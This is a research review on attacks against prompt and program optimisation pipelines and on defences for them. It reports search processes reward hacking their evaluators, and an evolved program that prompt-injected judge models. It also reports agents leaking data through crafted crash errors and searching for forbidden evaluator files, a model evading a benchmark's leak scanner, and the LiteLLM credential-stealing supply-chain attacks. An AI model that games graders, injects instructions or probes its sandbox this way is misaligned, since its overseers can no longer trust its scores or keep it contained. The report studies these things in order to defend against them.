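The longer run is a single case because two companion runs stalled before saving anything. The model that wrote the edits was fairly small, and Poudel and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that a stronger one would respect the markers more often.

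### AlphaEvolve's users report the same problem

Reward hacking can occur even when the search cannot reach the evaluation function, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months and reports that reward hacking was a frequent failure. In one experiment, a program created its own list type and redefined how its length was calculated. The evaluator was intact, but it used the length reported by the program's own list.

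Before each experiment started, a second model checked it for known loopholes. This caught common mistakes, but new ones still appeared during the runs. The study describes the problem as "frequent" but gives no rate, because it relies on interviews and logs. AlphaEvolve's developers co-wrote the study and had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes some of the loopholes. A checker can test a condition such as "this function is never negative" at only finitely many points, so the search can find functions that meet the condition at those points but not elsewhere. In another experiment, the instructions required a tiling method that works on a square grid of any size, but the evaluator tested only sizes that are perfect squares. The winning program was optimal for those sizes but unreliable for others.

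The most relevant case for security came from a logic puzzle. The evolved program could ask two yes-or-no questions to find a $110 prize, and cheap language models played three guards who lied or told the truth according to fixed rules. The search soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood the complicated questions. Later programs used simpler wording, and still later ones told the guards to abandon their roles. The average rose to $110. This technique is prompt injection, a term that appears in the search's own notes, though nobody had asked for an attack.

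Something similar happened in a game where the program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A cheap model that knew the function answered questions about it and was instructed not to reveal it. The search found questions that made the model reveal it anyway. Restricting the model to "yes" and "no" stopped this, but many of its answers were still wrong.

Both experiments were informal and deliberately used cheap models, and a stronger judge would probably be harder to manipulate. Still, in both cases the search found manipulative wording by itself.

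#### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve the design of a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. This probe detects requests for help with cyberattacks. One run tried about 2,500 designs and found one with a weighted test error of 2.53%, down from 3.53% for the starting design.

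The improvement on the validation data was larger than that. The researchers attribute a big early drop in validation error largely to luck, since the same design does better or worse depending on the random seed used in training. Scoring each design with several seeds reduced the problem.

They also used AlphaEvolve to generate prompts for testing the probes. Some prompts grew so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the metric counted the missing responses as successful attacks. The team changed the metric to count them as failures. Wahi's parser had the same fault, giving missing output a score of 3. A default of zero avoids rewarding missing output but can eliminate a good candidate, so recording "no valid result" as a separate outcome would be safer than any default score.

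### From accident to attack

A search may need hundreds of attempts to find a fault in its evaluator by chance, but an attacker who already knows about the fault can exploit it in one. The attack routes below follow from how the optimisation loops work, and not all of them have been tested experimentally.

| Fault | What happened by accident | How someone could use it on purpose | Access needed |
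|---|---|---|---|
| Default score for unreadable output | An empty prompt won | Contribute a prompt that breaks the output format | Membership of a shared prompt scheme |
| Wrong reference answer | The optimiser deleted a correct rule | Mislabel the cases that the rule covers | Permission to label data |
| A judge's favourite vocabulary | A fixed passage spread to every explanation | Contribute a prompt or session records that use it | A shared scheme or pool |
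| No check on the program's output | A program skipped the costly step | Contribute a program that does the same | A shared collection of programs |

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a model that learned, during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, to use empty symbols and gibberish to fool the model checking its answers. The researchers then tested a range of checking models against these two tricks and others. Because the faults were in the checker, a prompt search could trigger them too.

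Some evaluator faults exist before any search begins. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) examines software that checks mathematical answers. One checker allowed an error proportional to the size of the answer, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the number was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards. Anyone can find this fault by reading the code or trying a few numbers, without access to the pipeline that uses the checker.

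### Where the parallel fails

A search may be unable to exploit most evaluator faults. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit that found 28 defects in the checking programs of a benchmark in which coding agents revive old software. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and only two accepted wrong work. Rejecting correct work lowers scores, so a search loses some good candidates but does not favour those that trigger the fault. An attacker, however, might use such a fault to keep a security fix from passing the gate.

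The count of two is probably too low, though, because people investigate when good work fails but not when bad work passes. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model for the discrepancy. One checker in the audit graded a figure that the program reported about itself instead of recalculating it, and a fault like that could go unnoticed for a long time.

An attacker wants something other than a high score. A program that keeps every token wastes memory, but it does not steal anything. To plant a backdoor, an attacker would have to attach the hidden rule to a candidate that wins for some other reason, as happened when useful edits carried false rules through SkillOpt's gate. A rule that acts only on a secret trigger does not raise the score on ordinary tasks, so the search does not select for one. A pipeline that has never shown reward hacking may therefore still be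 easy to backdoor.

An attacker's ability to exploit a faulty evaluator also depends on access. A search gets a score from the real evaluator for every candidate, sometimes thousands of times, while an outsider who faces a private judge may get no feedback at all. An outsider also needs some influence over the agent or the files to make much use of a workspace that leaks answers. Insiders, regular contributors and anyone attacking a pipeline built from public components are in a better position.

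A search that exploits a faulty evaluator tends to overshoot. It keeps going until it reaches 100%, the score of an uncompressed model, or the values above ten billion that Ishibashi and colleagues saw in circle packing. Such implausible scores prompted people to investigate. An attacker only has to beat the current best candidate by a point, so checking for implausible scores will catch many accidents but may miss an attack.

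## Does tuning a prompt for performance make it easier to attack?

Optimising a prompt can make a system easier to attack even when the data is clean, the scores are correct and there is no fault for the search to exploit. A pipeline that scores only task success doesn't test whether the agent will later obey an instruction hidden in an email.

It is unclear whether tuning a prompt for performance makes prompt injection easier when no attacker interferes with the tuning. Only one very small experiment has tested this directly. Larger experiments have found that learning from harmless tasks can make agents more likely to carry out harmful requests, which is a related but different problem.

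### How tuning could hurt or help

Suppose the refund shop's starting prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions inside a customer's message. None of the training messages contains such an instruction, so this sentence never raises the prompt's score. An optimiser that rewrites the whole prompt may drop the sentence while adding useful rules about exchanges, and the carrier effect would then let the deletion pass the gate.

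Worked examples could also make a prompt easier to attack. MIPRO adds examples of successful runs to prompts, and most of these show an agent following instructions rather than refusing them. An agent that learns from them may become more likely to follow any instructions it reads.

Added text may also dilute the safety rules. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that a rule of $L_0$ tokens followed by $L_F$ tokens of examples gets a share of the model's attention of roughly

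$$\frac{L_0}{L_0 + L_F}.$$

If a model spread its attention evenly, a 50-token rule would get 25% of it in a 200-token prompt and 2.5% in a 2,000-token prompt. Real models don't spread their attention evenly, and a smaller share may not change their behaviour. In the team's experiments with jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of refusing), examples reduced safe responses by 6.6 points on average when the prompt set safe answers as the task, but increased safe responses by 2.0 points when the prompt gave the model the role of a safe assistant. Diluted attention should affect both prompts, so it can't fully explain the results.

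Finally, a more capable agent is better at carrying out an attacker's request, such as sending an email that a less capable agent might not be able to work out how to send.

But tuning could also make a prompt harder to attack. If a classifier has a precise definition of a refund request and only two permitted answers, injected text has few ways to change the output. An optimiser may also add unrequested safety rules, as in Zhao and colleagues' run on harmful requests, although that protection disappeared under other metrics.

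### A small benchmark and its correction

*Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?* (Ahamed, 2026) tested prompt injection directly. Imran Ahamed, who co-founded a company that builds AI agents for cybersecurity, published the benchmark in a blog post with its code and data. Ahamed originally ranked three DSPy optimisers by security, with BootstrapFewShot (which adds worked examples to the prompt) first, MIPROv2 second and GEPA third.

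**On 26 June 2026 Ahamed withdrew that ranking, which came from a single random seed.** With two more seeds, BootstrapFewShot ranked last on average on the harder attack, and the other two were level.

The benchmark uses the office tasks in AgentDojo, a test suite from ETH Zurich for attacks on agents that use tools. The optimisers' training data consisted of synthetic questions about the agent's calendar, emails and files, and included no attacks. Each version of the agent was then tested on five user tasks, with one injected goal and two attacks, one simple and one harder. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, which also judged its answers during training, while AgentDojo's checks scored the final tests.

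| Agent | Tasks completed under the simple attack, first seed | Simple attack resisted, first seed | Harder attack resisted, first seed | Harder attack resisted, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 0% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| BootstrapFewShot | 60% | 100% | 60% | 60.0% |
| MIPROv2 | 40% | 80% | 60% | 73.3% |
| GEPA | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 73.3% |

Three results held with the extra seeds. The unoptimised agent still completed no tasks, and the BootstrapFewShot agent still completed 60% of tasks and always resisted the simple attack. All three optimised agents resisted the harder attack less often than the unoptimised one.

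The evidence for that last claim, which bears most directly on the question, is weak. Each percentage comes from 15 trials, made up of five tasks run with three seeds. MIPROv2 and GEPA each did worse than the unoptimised agent by one trial (73.3% against 80%, or 11 trials against 12). BootstrapFewShot did worse by three trials (60%, or 9 trials). That difference is about 1.2 standard errors even if the trials are treated as independent, and they reuse the same five tasks. Ahamed calls the trend suggestive and recommends treating the results as a hypothesis.

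The unoptimised agent's 0% completion rate is a bigger problem than the sample size. Ahamed had expected at least 30% to 40%, but the agent called the wrong tools, passed them the wrong arguments or failed to find the answer in what they returned. An agent this incompetent will resist some attacks because it can't do much. Any change that made it work might also have made it easier to hijack, so the comparison doesn't show whether optimisation made the agent less cautious or only more capable. A better baseline would be a hand-written prompt with about the same completion rate as the optimised ones.

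### Larger effects on harmful requests

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save lessons from past tasks and read the relevant ones before new tasks. The lessons came only from harmless web and household tasks, and the models' weights stayed fixed. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks.

The attack success rate rose in all 21 pairings of seven models with three benchmarks. On harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This is much stronger evidence than Ahamed's, but the harmful instruction usually came from the agent's own user, so an agent could have become more obedient to its user without getting worse at recognising instructions hidden in data.

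The researchers also tested whether the extra length caused the increase by replacing the lessons with an equally long addition to the system instructions. In this second set of runs, GPT-4o's rate on the browser tasks was 51% with the lessons and 38% with the expanded instructions. Across five models and two benchmarks, the expansion alone changed the rate by at most 3.3 points. The content of the lessons mattered far more than their length, at least for prompts of this size.

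Some of the increase came from greater competence. The team examined household tasks in which the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, this happened mainly because the lessons had fixed the agent's output format and let it finish a task it had previously failed. Most of the other cases involved lessons that encouraged the agent to act. Adding lessons about refusing harmful tasks limited the damage, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

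In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the experiment closest to an ordinary optimisation run. They used a search method called AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B to improve a coding workflow over 20 rounds, optimising only for success on ordinary programming problems. Afterwards, the refusal rate on a separate set of harmful coding requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate had risen from 54.4% to 83.1%.

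The winning workflow looked harmless. It generated three solutions and chose the best, but the selection step tended to prefer the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one. Adding a safety instruction to that step reduced the attack success rate only to 77.5%, so a reviewer who looked only for missing safety rules would not have found the cause. The size of the effect may not generalise, because this was one workflow on one model.

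### Using optimisation to harden a prompt

An operator can also give the optimiser examples of attacks to learn from. Gao, Kotta and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent GIS Systems*, did this for a commercial assistant that helps people find satellite images and other geographic data. They ran DSPy's BootstrapFewShot on selected examples of attacks. To test the assistant, they had a model play eight kinds of attacker in conversations of up to three turns, with 100 attempts by each attacker before optimisation and 100 after.

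| Attacker's aim | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the system prompt and internal addresses | 0% | 0% |
| Obtain access credentials | 0% | 0% |
| Get help with unrelated topics | 77% | 66% |
| Draw the agent into casual chat | 12% | 10% |
| Manipulate it by mentioning competitors | 39.0% | 39.4% |
| Get products with impossible specifications | 29% | 31% |
| Get recommendations without giving a location | 20.8% | 21.8% |
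| Break the required output format | 1% | 0% |

The original prompt already stopped every attempt in the two attacks aimed at secrets, so tuning could not improve these results. The paper gives them a margin of error of zero, but no successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 3%.

The 11-point improvement on unrelated topics is about 1.7 standard errors and the best of eight comparisons, so it may be partly luck. The three small regressions could easily be due to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that optimisation can make an already robust agent overreact to weak signs of an attack, but these figures can't confirm that.

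They also removed the explicit prohibitions from the prompt and repeated the test on unrelated topics. The attacker succeeded about 74% of the time, no more often than with the prohibitions. Optimising the prompt without them reduced the rate to 60%. Losing a safety rule therefore matters only if the rule was working, so operators should test that before assuming a longer list of prohibitions is safer.

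Gao and colleagues report that hardening did not degrade task performance, but they give no task scores. They used the same model, Grok 4.1 Fast, as agent, attacker and judge. They tested only attacks made through the conversation and left injection through geographic data for future work.

### Making security part of the score

A prompt's accuracy score is a poor guide to its safety. In *Survival of the Safest*, Sinha, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested prompts from four accuracy-only optimisers on 150 harmful requests, and the safety scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. The comparison leaves out the original prompts, so it doesn't show whether tuning reduced safety. Optimising for safety as well as accuracy may make prompts less accurate. On a spelling task, the most accurate prompt scored 0.72 for accuracy and 0.41 for safety, while the team's own method, which optimised both, scored 0.61 and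 0.93.

Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, added safety to a search over the whole *harness*, the code that builds prompts, calls the model and reads its outputs. Their score is

$$R = \text{accuracy} + \lambda_s\,\text{safety} - \lambda_t\,\text{tokens},$$

where $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_t$ set the weight of safety and cost. Half of the safety measure rewards refusing unsafe requests and half rewards helping with similar harmless ones, so an agent that refuses everything gets 0.5. An earlier harness search that optimised only accuracy scored 0.569, barely better than that, while MoMHa scored 0.781. Part of the gain came from written safety guidance for the optimiser, without which the score was 0.716. TextGrad reached 0.747, and with 150 test examples its gap to MoMHa could be chance.

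A weighted sum has a weakness, because a large gain in one goal can hide a loss in the other. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, instead look at the goal that is furthest behind. For harness $H$, let $f_j(H)$ be its score on goal $j$, $z_j^*$ the best score seen so far on that goal and $\lambda_j$ the goal's weight. The search tries to minimise

$$\max_j\ \lambda_j\,\big|z_j^* - f_j(H)\big|.$$

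Suppose one harness scores 0.90 for working code and 0.50 for security, another scores 0.65 and 0.70, and the best score so far on each goal is 1. With equal weights, the first harness ranks higher by the sum, with an average of 0.70 against 0.675, but the second ranks higher by the shortfall rule because its worst shortfall is 0.35 against 0.50. The system keeps several harnesses, each with different weights.

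Yu and colleagues tested this on coding tasks that require a program to pass its normal tests and withstand a known exploit. On one benchmark's 30 search tasks, the full system reached 93.3% for security, compared with 73.3% when a weighted sum replaced the shortfall rule and 60.0% with a fixed minimum for security. The fixed minimum probably did worst because a candidate gains nothing from being safer once it meets the minimum.

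Another search rewarded only working code. Security rose by 3.3 points on the search tasks but fell by 3.4 on unseen tasks with unfamiliar kinds of bug. On a second benchmark, it rose by 3.6 on the search tasks and fell by 7.1 on the unseen ones. These falls amount to about one task out of 30 and two out of 28, so they only weakly support the idea that tuning for performance harms security.

#### A perfect score for insecure code

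One variant of the search scored 100% for working code and security combined on the same 30 tasks, compared with 46.7% for the original harness. Its optimiser could read the grader's raw error output, and its acceptance rule admitted any new version whose pass rate for working code did not fall. The researchers inspected the winning harness's code and found that it was not secure, although it had blocked every exploit in the tests.

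In another system they tested, the Darwin Gödel Machine, the search repeatedly wrote features of the search tasks into the agent's scaffold. One version treated every bug as the same kind of memory error. The system's security score rose by 20 points on the search tasks but did not improve on unseen tasks with unfamiliar bugs.

Yu and colleagues therefore base their claims on tasks that the search never used. Their method produced working, secure code on 86.7% of unseen tasks with familiar kinds of bug, compared with 50.0% for the original harness. On unseen tasks with unfamiliar kinds of bug, the figures were 66.7% and 36.7%. Measured on security alone, the method's gain shrank from 36.6 points on the search tasks to 20.0 on the tasks with unfamiliar bugs.

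Including security in the objective can therefore help, but the search can then exploit flaws in the security evaluator too. A prompt tuned against 30 known injections might block only those 30. Testing it on unseen attacks would reveal that problem, but not a fault shared by all the tests, such as a judge that mistakes a polite refusal for a blocked attack.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would compare optimised prompts with hand-written ones that complete a similar share of tasks. It would place the attacks in the data that the agent reads and adapt them to the agent's defences. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends adaptive tests for agent hijacking because a system that stops known attacks may still have other weaknesses.

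A study would need about 290 independent trials per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in resistance from 80% to 70% at the 5% significance level, and Ahamed had 15. The planned next version has about 20 tasks in each of four suites, with three seeds, which gives about 240 trials per optimiser for each attack. Because tasks are repeated, these would be worth somewhat less than 240 independent trials, but they would still be a large improvement. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since the first version took under an hour and cost at most $20.

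## What can be attacked in the software that runs the loop?

An attacker who gets into the software that runs the loop can rewrite the prompt directly, without relying on the optimiser to act on poisoned data or false scores. They can also steal passwords. In 2026, attackers twice inserted password-stealing code into LiteLLM, a package that DSPy and many other tools use to call language models.

### What a pipeline is allowed to do

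Optimisation pipelines tend to collect permissions, because the same software reads the data, calls the models and stores the result.

| Permission | Why the loop has it | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Keys for model services | It calls the target model, the optimiser and often a judge | Run up bills and use anything else the keys open |
| Customer data | Real messages make realistic tasks | Copy it |
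| Write access to the production prompt | The pipeline stores winners automatically | Replace the prompt without passing the gate |
| Running generated code, in program search | The evaluator has to run a program to score it | Read files and passwords on the same machine |

Many companies keep their prompts in a registry, a database that stores each version and marks one as live. Anyone who can change which version is live can deploy a prompt that hasn't passed the pre-release tests.

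A gateway such as LiteLLM concentrates the risk because it passes messages between the pipeline and every model and often stores the API keys for all of them.

### The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and anything stored in environment variables, where programs often keep their model keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

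The attackers got the publishing password through Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM's build system ran to check software for known faults. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that, five days earlier, the attackers had changed version labels in a Trivy repository to point to a malicious release. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to an exact release, so its build system ran the malicious one. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name two other weaknesses: the publishing passwords were long-lived and stored in environment variables, and every build step shared one environment. The scanner could read those passwords even though it did not need them.

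DSPy users were exposed because installing DSPy also installs LiteLLM as a dependency. Of the two malicious LiteLLM versions, 1.82.8 was more dangerous to them. It added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so having the package installed was enough for the malicious code to run. In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs the gateway server, which a script using LiteLLM only as a library would probably not have loaded.

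Prodigy, a data-labelling product whose company plugins depend on DSPy, warned its customers to check their LiteLLM version, though its download logs showed no plugin installations during the affected period. People who already had DSPy and did not upgrade LiteLLM that day were safe. So were users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software), which pins its dependencies.

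#### How long was it available, and how many did it affect?

The published times conflict.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers publish 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers publish 1.82.8 |
| About 11:20 | PyPI quarantines both versions, by LiteLLM's estimate of 40 minutes |
| 11:48 | A researcher at FutureSearch discovers the attack |
| 13:38 | PyPI quarantines the packages, by another public timeline |
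| 16:00 | PyPI has deleted both versions |

The 40-minute estimate is hard to reconcile with the discovery time in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, because it would mean PyPI acted almost half an hour before the discovery. The later quarantine time, three hours after the first upload, fits that discovery time better. LiteLLM asks anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check, and an operator should use that longer window.

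The discovery was partly luck. The file in version 1.82.8 started a new Python process, which ran the file again and started another, until the researcher's machine ran out of memory. Without that bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, gives the largest impact figures, at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The entry's summary is marked as AI-generated, and "impacting" could cover anything from depending on LiteLLM to losing passwords. The figures average more than 170 pipelines per organisation, so they may count systems that could have been exposed, and they are not a reliable count of thefts. The pipelines are automated software builds in general, and few of them are likely to optimise prompts.

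#### Theft is not manipulation

LiteLLM's account describes credential theft but does not report that the attackers changed a score, critique or prompt. The incident shows that attackers can get code onto machines that run optimisation loops, but not that anyone has used this access to steer a loop.

Malicious code inside a gateway could alter the target model's answers, the judge's scores and the optimiser's edits, because all of them pass through it. An attacker would then control every score, as Zhao and colleagues assumed in their strongest attack. A stolen registry password could also let someone change the live prompt weeks after the operator had removed the malicious package. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) advises anyone who ran the software to assume that all credentials within its reach were exposed and to replace them.

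### A malicious release with a genuine signature

After March, LiteLLM separated its build steps and began signing its Docker images so users could verify where a release came from. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that ended up in a public code repository in May. The key led to the theft of three GitHub tokens, which are credentials for the site that hosts LiteLLM's code. An approval step offers little protection if one intruder can both submit and approve a package. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens to do both with the malicious packages.

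The package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). This time the public Docker images, including the one labelled "latest", were also infected and stayed up for about another hour. The code took model keys from the gateway's database and passwords from the machine, and it installed a backdoor (here meaning hidden remote access, not a trigger in a prompt). The October attack was potentially worse for an optimisation pipeline than the March one, because an intruder with remote access could come back and edit prompts or scores.

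### Faults in the gateway itself

An attacker may not need a malicious release if the genuine software has a fault. LiteLLM disclosed several in 2026.

| Fault | What it allowed | Main condition | First stable release with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35030 | Bypassing the login | An optional login method was switched on | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42208 | Injecting database commands through the API key check | A version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | 1.83.7 |
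| CVE-2026-30623 | Running commands on the server | The attacker had a valid key | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-48710 | Reaching management functions without logging in | An unusual set-up that met three conditions | 1.84.0 |

Pinning a version keeps out a malicious new release, but it also leaves old faults in place until someone updates. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to pin 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later verified release. Both 1.82.6 and the clean replacement, 1.83.0, contained the database fault.

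A logging fault disclosed in March is more directly relevant to optimisation. If an operator's custom safety filter returned the whole request, LiteLLM could copy the sender's API key into its logs. A pipeline that builds its training tasks from these logs could then pass the key to the optimiser, which might copy it into a prompt.

The same kinds of fault would be especially serious in a prompt registry, where an attacker might only need to bypass the login to replace the live prompt.

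### The boundary between candidate and evaluator

Program search runs untrusted code by design, because the evaluator has to run each candidate program to score it. Unless the candidate is isolated from the evaluator, it can read whatever the evaluator can read. Agents in Wahi's tests found old answers in their workspace, and OpenEvolve accepted edits outside the region that its comments marked as editable. A candidate can also leak information through the error message that the evaluator returns when a program crashes.

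#### AgenticEvolve's audit

In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of leak in their own experiments. In their system, agents improve a program over many rounds and submit versions to an evaluator whose test cases they cannot see. In a comparison version, the agents cannot run experiments between submissions. The main audit covered 90 runs on two tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling factory jobs. These runs used three inexpensive models and included OpenEvolve as a second comparison.

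Of 131 failed evaluations, 120 returned an error message that included the evaluator's location on disk. Each message created an opportunity for attack, but no program or script in those runs used the location or obtained hidden test data.

Two runs, both from the version without experiments, used error messages to get results out. In one, the agent first checked whether it would receive the text of an error. It then submitted a program that tried about 150 packing rules on data it had generated itself, crashed on purpose and listed the rankings in the error. The researchers had removed the agent's tool for running experiments, but the agent could use the evaluator instead because it still ran code and returned text. In the other run, a program returned its own internal counters.

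Three other scripts were meant to infer the hidden test cases from the scores, but all failed. One agent claimed success, but only 1.1% of its values matched, which is about the rate expected from guessing among 81 possible item sizes.

An earlier run on a different task, finding equations that fit data, went further. An error revealed the evaluator's location, and later programs searched the folder, loaded a training file that this version was not allowed to use, and returned calculations in their error messages. The resulting answer then spread to the two other groups of programs in the search. The file contained training data, so the test set stayed hidden, but the run broke the rules of the comparison.

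Peng and colleagues made two changes and replaced the affected set of runs with new ones. They limited error messages to the type of error and the line where it occurred, plus an explanation if the evaluator itself had rejected the program. They also added a check that rejected programs that opened files or loaded anything beyond two mathematical libraries. In the new runs, 14 submissions still tried to extract information, but none succeeded.

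The system still has no operating-system sandbox to block access to forbidden files. Instead, the agents are told which files to avoid, and the researchers check the records afterwards. In one run, a script searched the computer for the evaluator's source code despite this instruction, but did not find it. Checking the records can reveal a breach only after it has happened, and only if it left a trace in them.

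#### Reading and writing in Evo-Bench

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model can improve an agent's harness. It runs the optimiser and the agent under test in separate sandboxes, and it restricts what the optimiser can change more than what it can see.

| Material | Optimiser | Agent under test |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | Reads and writes | Gets a read-only copy |
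| Validation tasks | Reads | Reads, with the answers removed |
| Validation answers, scores and trajectories | Reads | No access |
| Scoring code and the count of attempts | Cannot change | No access |
| Held-out tasks | No access | Sees them only after the harness is frozen |

Blocking an optimiser's access to the scoring code stops it from rewriting its own grader. But an optimiser that can read the answers and write the harness could still copy the answers into the harness. File permissions can't prevent this because the optimiser has to be able to edit the harness. Huang and colleagues therefore scan the harness and the trajectories for protected information. They also base the final score on 448 separate tasks, for which memorised validation answers would be useless.

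The agents needed web access for some tasks, so they could also look up benchmark answers online. A scanner checked what they retrieved, and any trial with a confirmed match scored zero. A second, AI-based audit of the full records found that one of the nine models tested as optimisers, MiniMax M3, had evaded the scanner. Pattern matching alone would have missed this. Each model had only one run, and the study did not remove the barriers one at a time, so it cannot show how much cheating each barrier prevents.

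### Defensive measures

**Pinning dependencies** by hash, a fingerprint of a file's contents, would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases. Pinning by version label is weaker because attackers can move labels, as they did in the Trivy attack. Dholakia and Jaff also plan a waiting period before adopting new releases. A one-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, since each malicious version was gone within hours, but urgent security fixes need an exception.

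**Narrow credentials** limit what a thief gets. The part of the loop that proposes prompts needs a model key, preferably with a spending limit, but no permission to publish. A separate process can hold that permission and use credentials that expire within minutes. The October attack shows that submitting a change and approving it should also require different credentials.

**Isolated execution** means running each candidate program in a sandbox with no passwords, no network access unless the task requires it, and only the files it needs. The scoring code and reference answers should stay outside the sandbox, where the scoring code receives the program's output. Such a sandbox would have blocked the file search in AgenticEvolve's discarded run.

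**Limiting error output** closes the channel that AgenticEvolve's agents used, but makes the search somewhat less effective. GEPA's optimiser, for example, learns from compiler errors and would learn less if it received only "failed". A reasonable compromise is to return the error type and line number, and store the full message where only people can read it.

**Signed prompt versions** protect a prompt between approval and use. The approver signs the exact text with a private key, and the production system rejects any prompt without a matching signature. An intruder who can edit the registry but does not have the key cannot insert a new prompt, though they might still restore an old signed one unless the system also checks the version number. The key has to stay outside the loop, or a compromised pipeline will sign whatever the attacker wants, as LiteLLM's did. A signature also does not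 protect against a poisoned rule that was already in the prompt at approval.

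## Which checks keep a corrupted candidate from being adopted?

A signature can't reveal a poisoned rule, so an operator has to find the rule before approving the prompt. Some defences act early in the loop. Query markers change what the optimiser reads, and APAgg cleans prompts as a server merges them. Other checks examine the finished candidate before the pipeline adopts it.

Checking a rule only once it is in use is a poor alternative to checking it before adoption. *EvoSkill Injection* (2026) tested two extra system-prompt instructions, one for verifying skills and one for resolving conflicts between skills. The agents gave fewer harmful responses but also refused more often, and they kept generating and storing malicious skills.

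### PROCTOR's acceptance rule

Wahi built PROCTOR in response to the failures in the contract and code-quality pipelines. The system divides the work among four roles. The Critic reads failed training cases and explains what went wrong, but it can't propose wording. The Optimizer drafts a patch to the prompt, and the Teacher reviews the text of the patch. Only the Orchestrator has tools, so only it can run tests or change the prompt.

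Let $S$ be the current prompt, $p$ a patch and $S \oplus p$ the patched prompt. PROCTOR applies the patch only if

$$M(p) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad T(p) = 1,$$

and keeps it only if

$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S).$$

$M(p)$ is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, $T(p)$ is 1 if the Teacher approves, and $R$ is the share of training cases that a prompt passes. If $M(p) = 0$, the patch fails even if the Teacher approves it. Wahi puts the mechanical checks first because good writing can lead a model to approve a bad patch but has no effect on a script that counts edits.

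The mechanical checks require four things:

- The patch adds at most one example.
- It makes at most two edits to the instructions, or five if the Critic has called for restructuring.
- It doesn't tell the agent to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services.
- The patched prompt still loads correctly and keeps the same task and output format.

The Teacher checks what a script can't, such as whether a new rule would still be right on cases the Optimizer has never seen. A rejected patch goes back to the Optimizer with the reason, for up to three attempts.

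These conditions would do little against poisoned reference answers, such as the refund shop contractor's false labels on messages with a promotional code. A one-sentence rule about that code breaks none of the mechanical limits, and it raises $R$ because $R$ depends on the contractor's answers. Only the Teacher could stop the rule, but it looks like shop policy. A rule whose trigger appears in no training case could also get through, because PROCTOR accepts ties.

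### The five layers

| Layer | How it works |
|---|---|
| Isolated test runs | The agent works in a sandbox without file tools or old results |
| Separated roles | No component can both propose a change and apply it |
| Mechanical checks | Fixed rules reject a patch before the Teacher sees it |
| Frozen held-out tasks | The Orchestrator splits the cases once, and the other roles never see the held-out part |
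| Canary cases | The test suite includes a case that no honest agent can pass |

The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher start each round with no memory of earlier ones, so only the prompt and a scorecard carry over, and a person can read both.

PROCTOR's held-out layer gives limited protection. It raises a warning if the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't, but the warning doesn't block the patch. Seven of the ten suites have no held-out part because they contain fewer than 20 cases. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi thinks such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain is only two extra passes, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the number of passes by one.

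**A canary case** is a faulty test case that agents can pass only by copying the stored answer. The idea came from the faulty contract case about a full stop. PROCTOR now plants such cases deliberately and starts an audit if a suite scores 100%. A canary can reveal a leak even if nobody knows how the answers got out.

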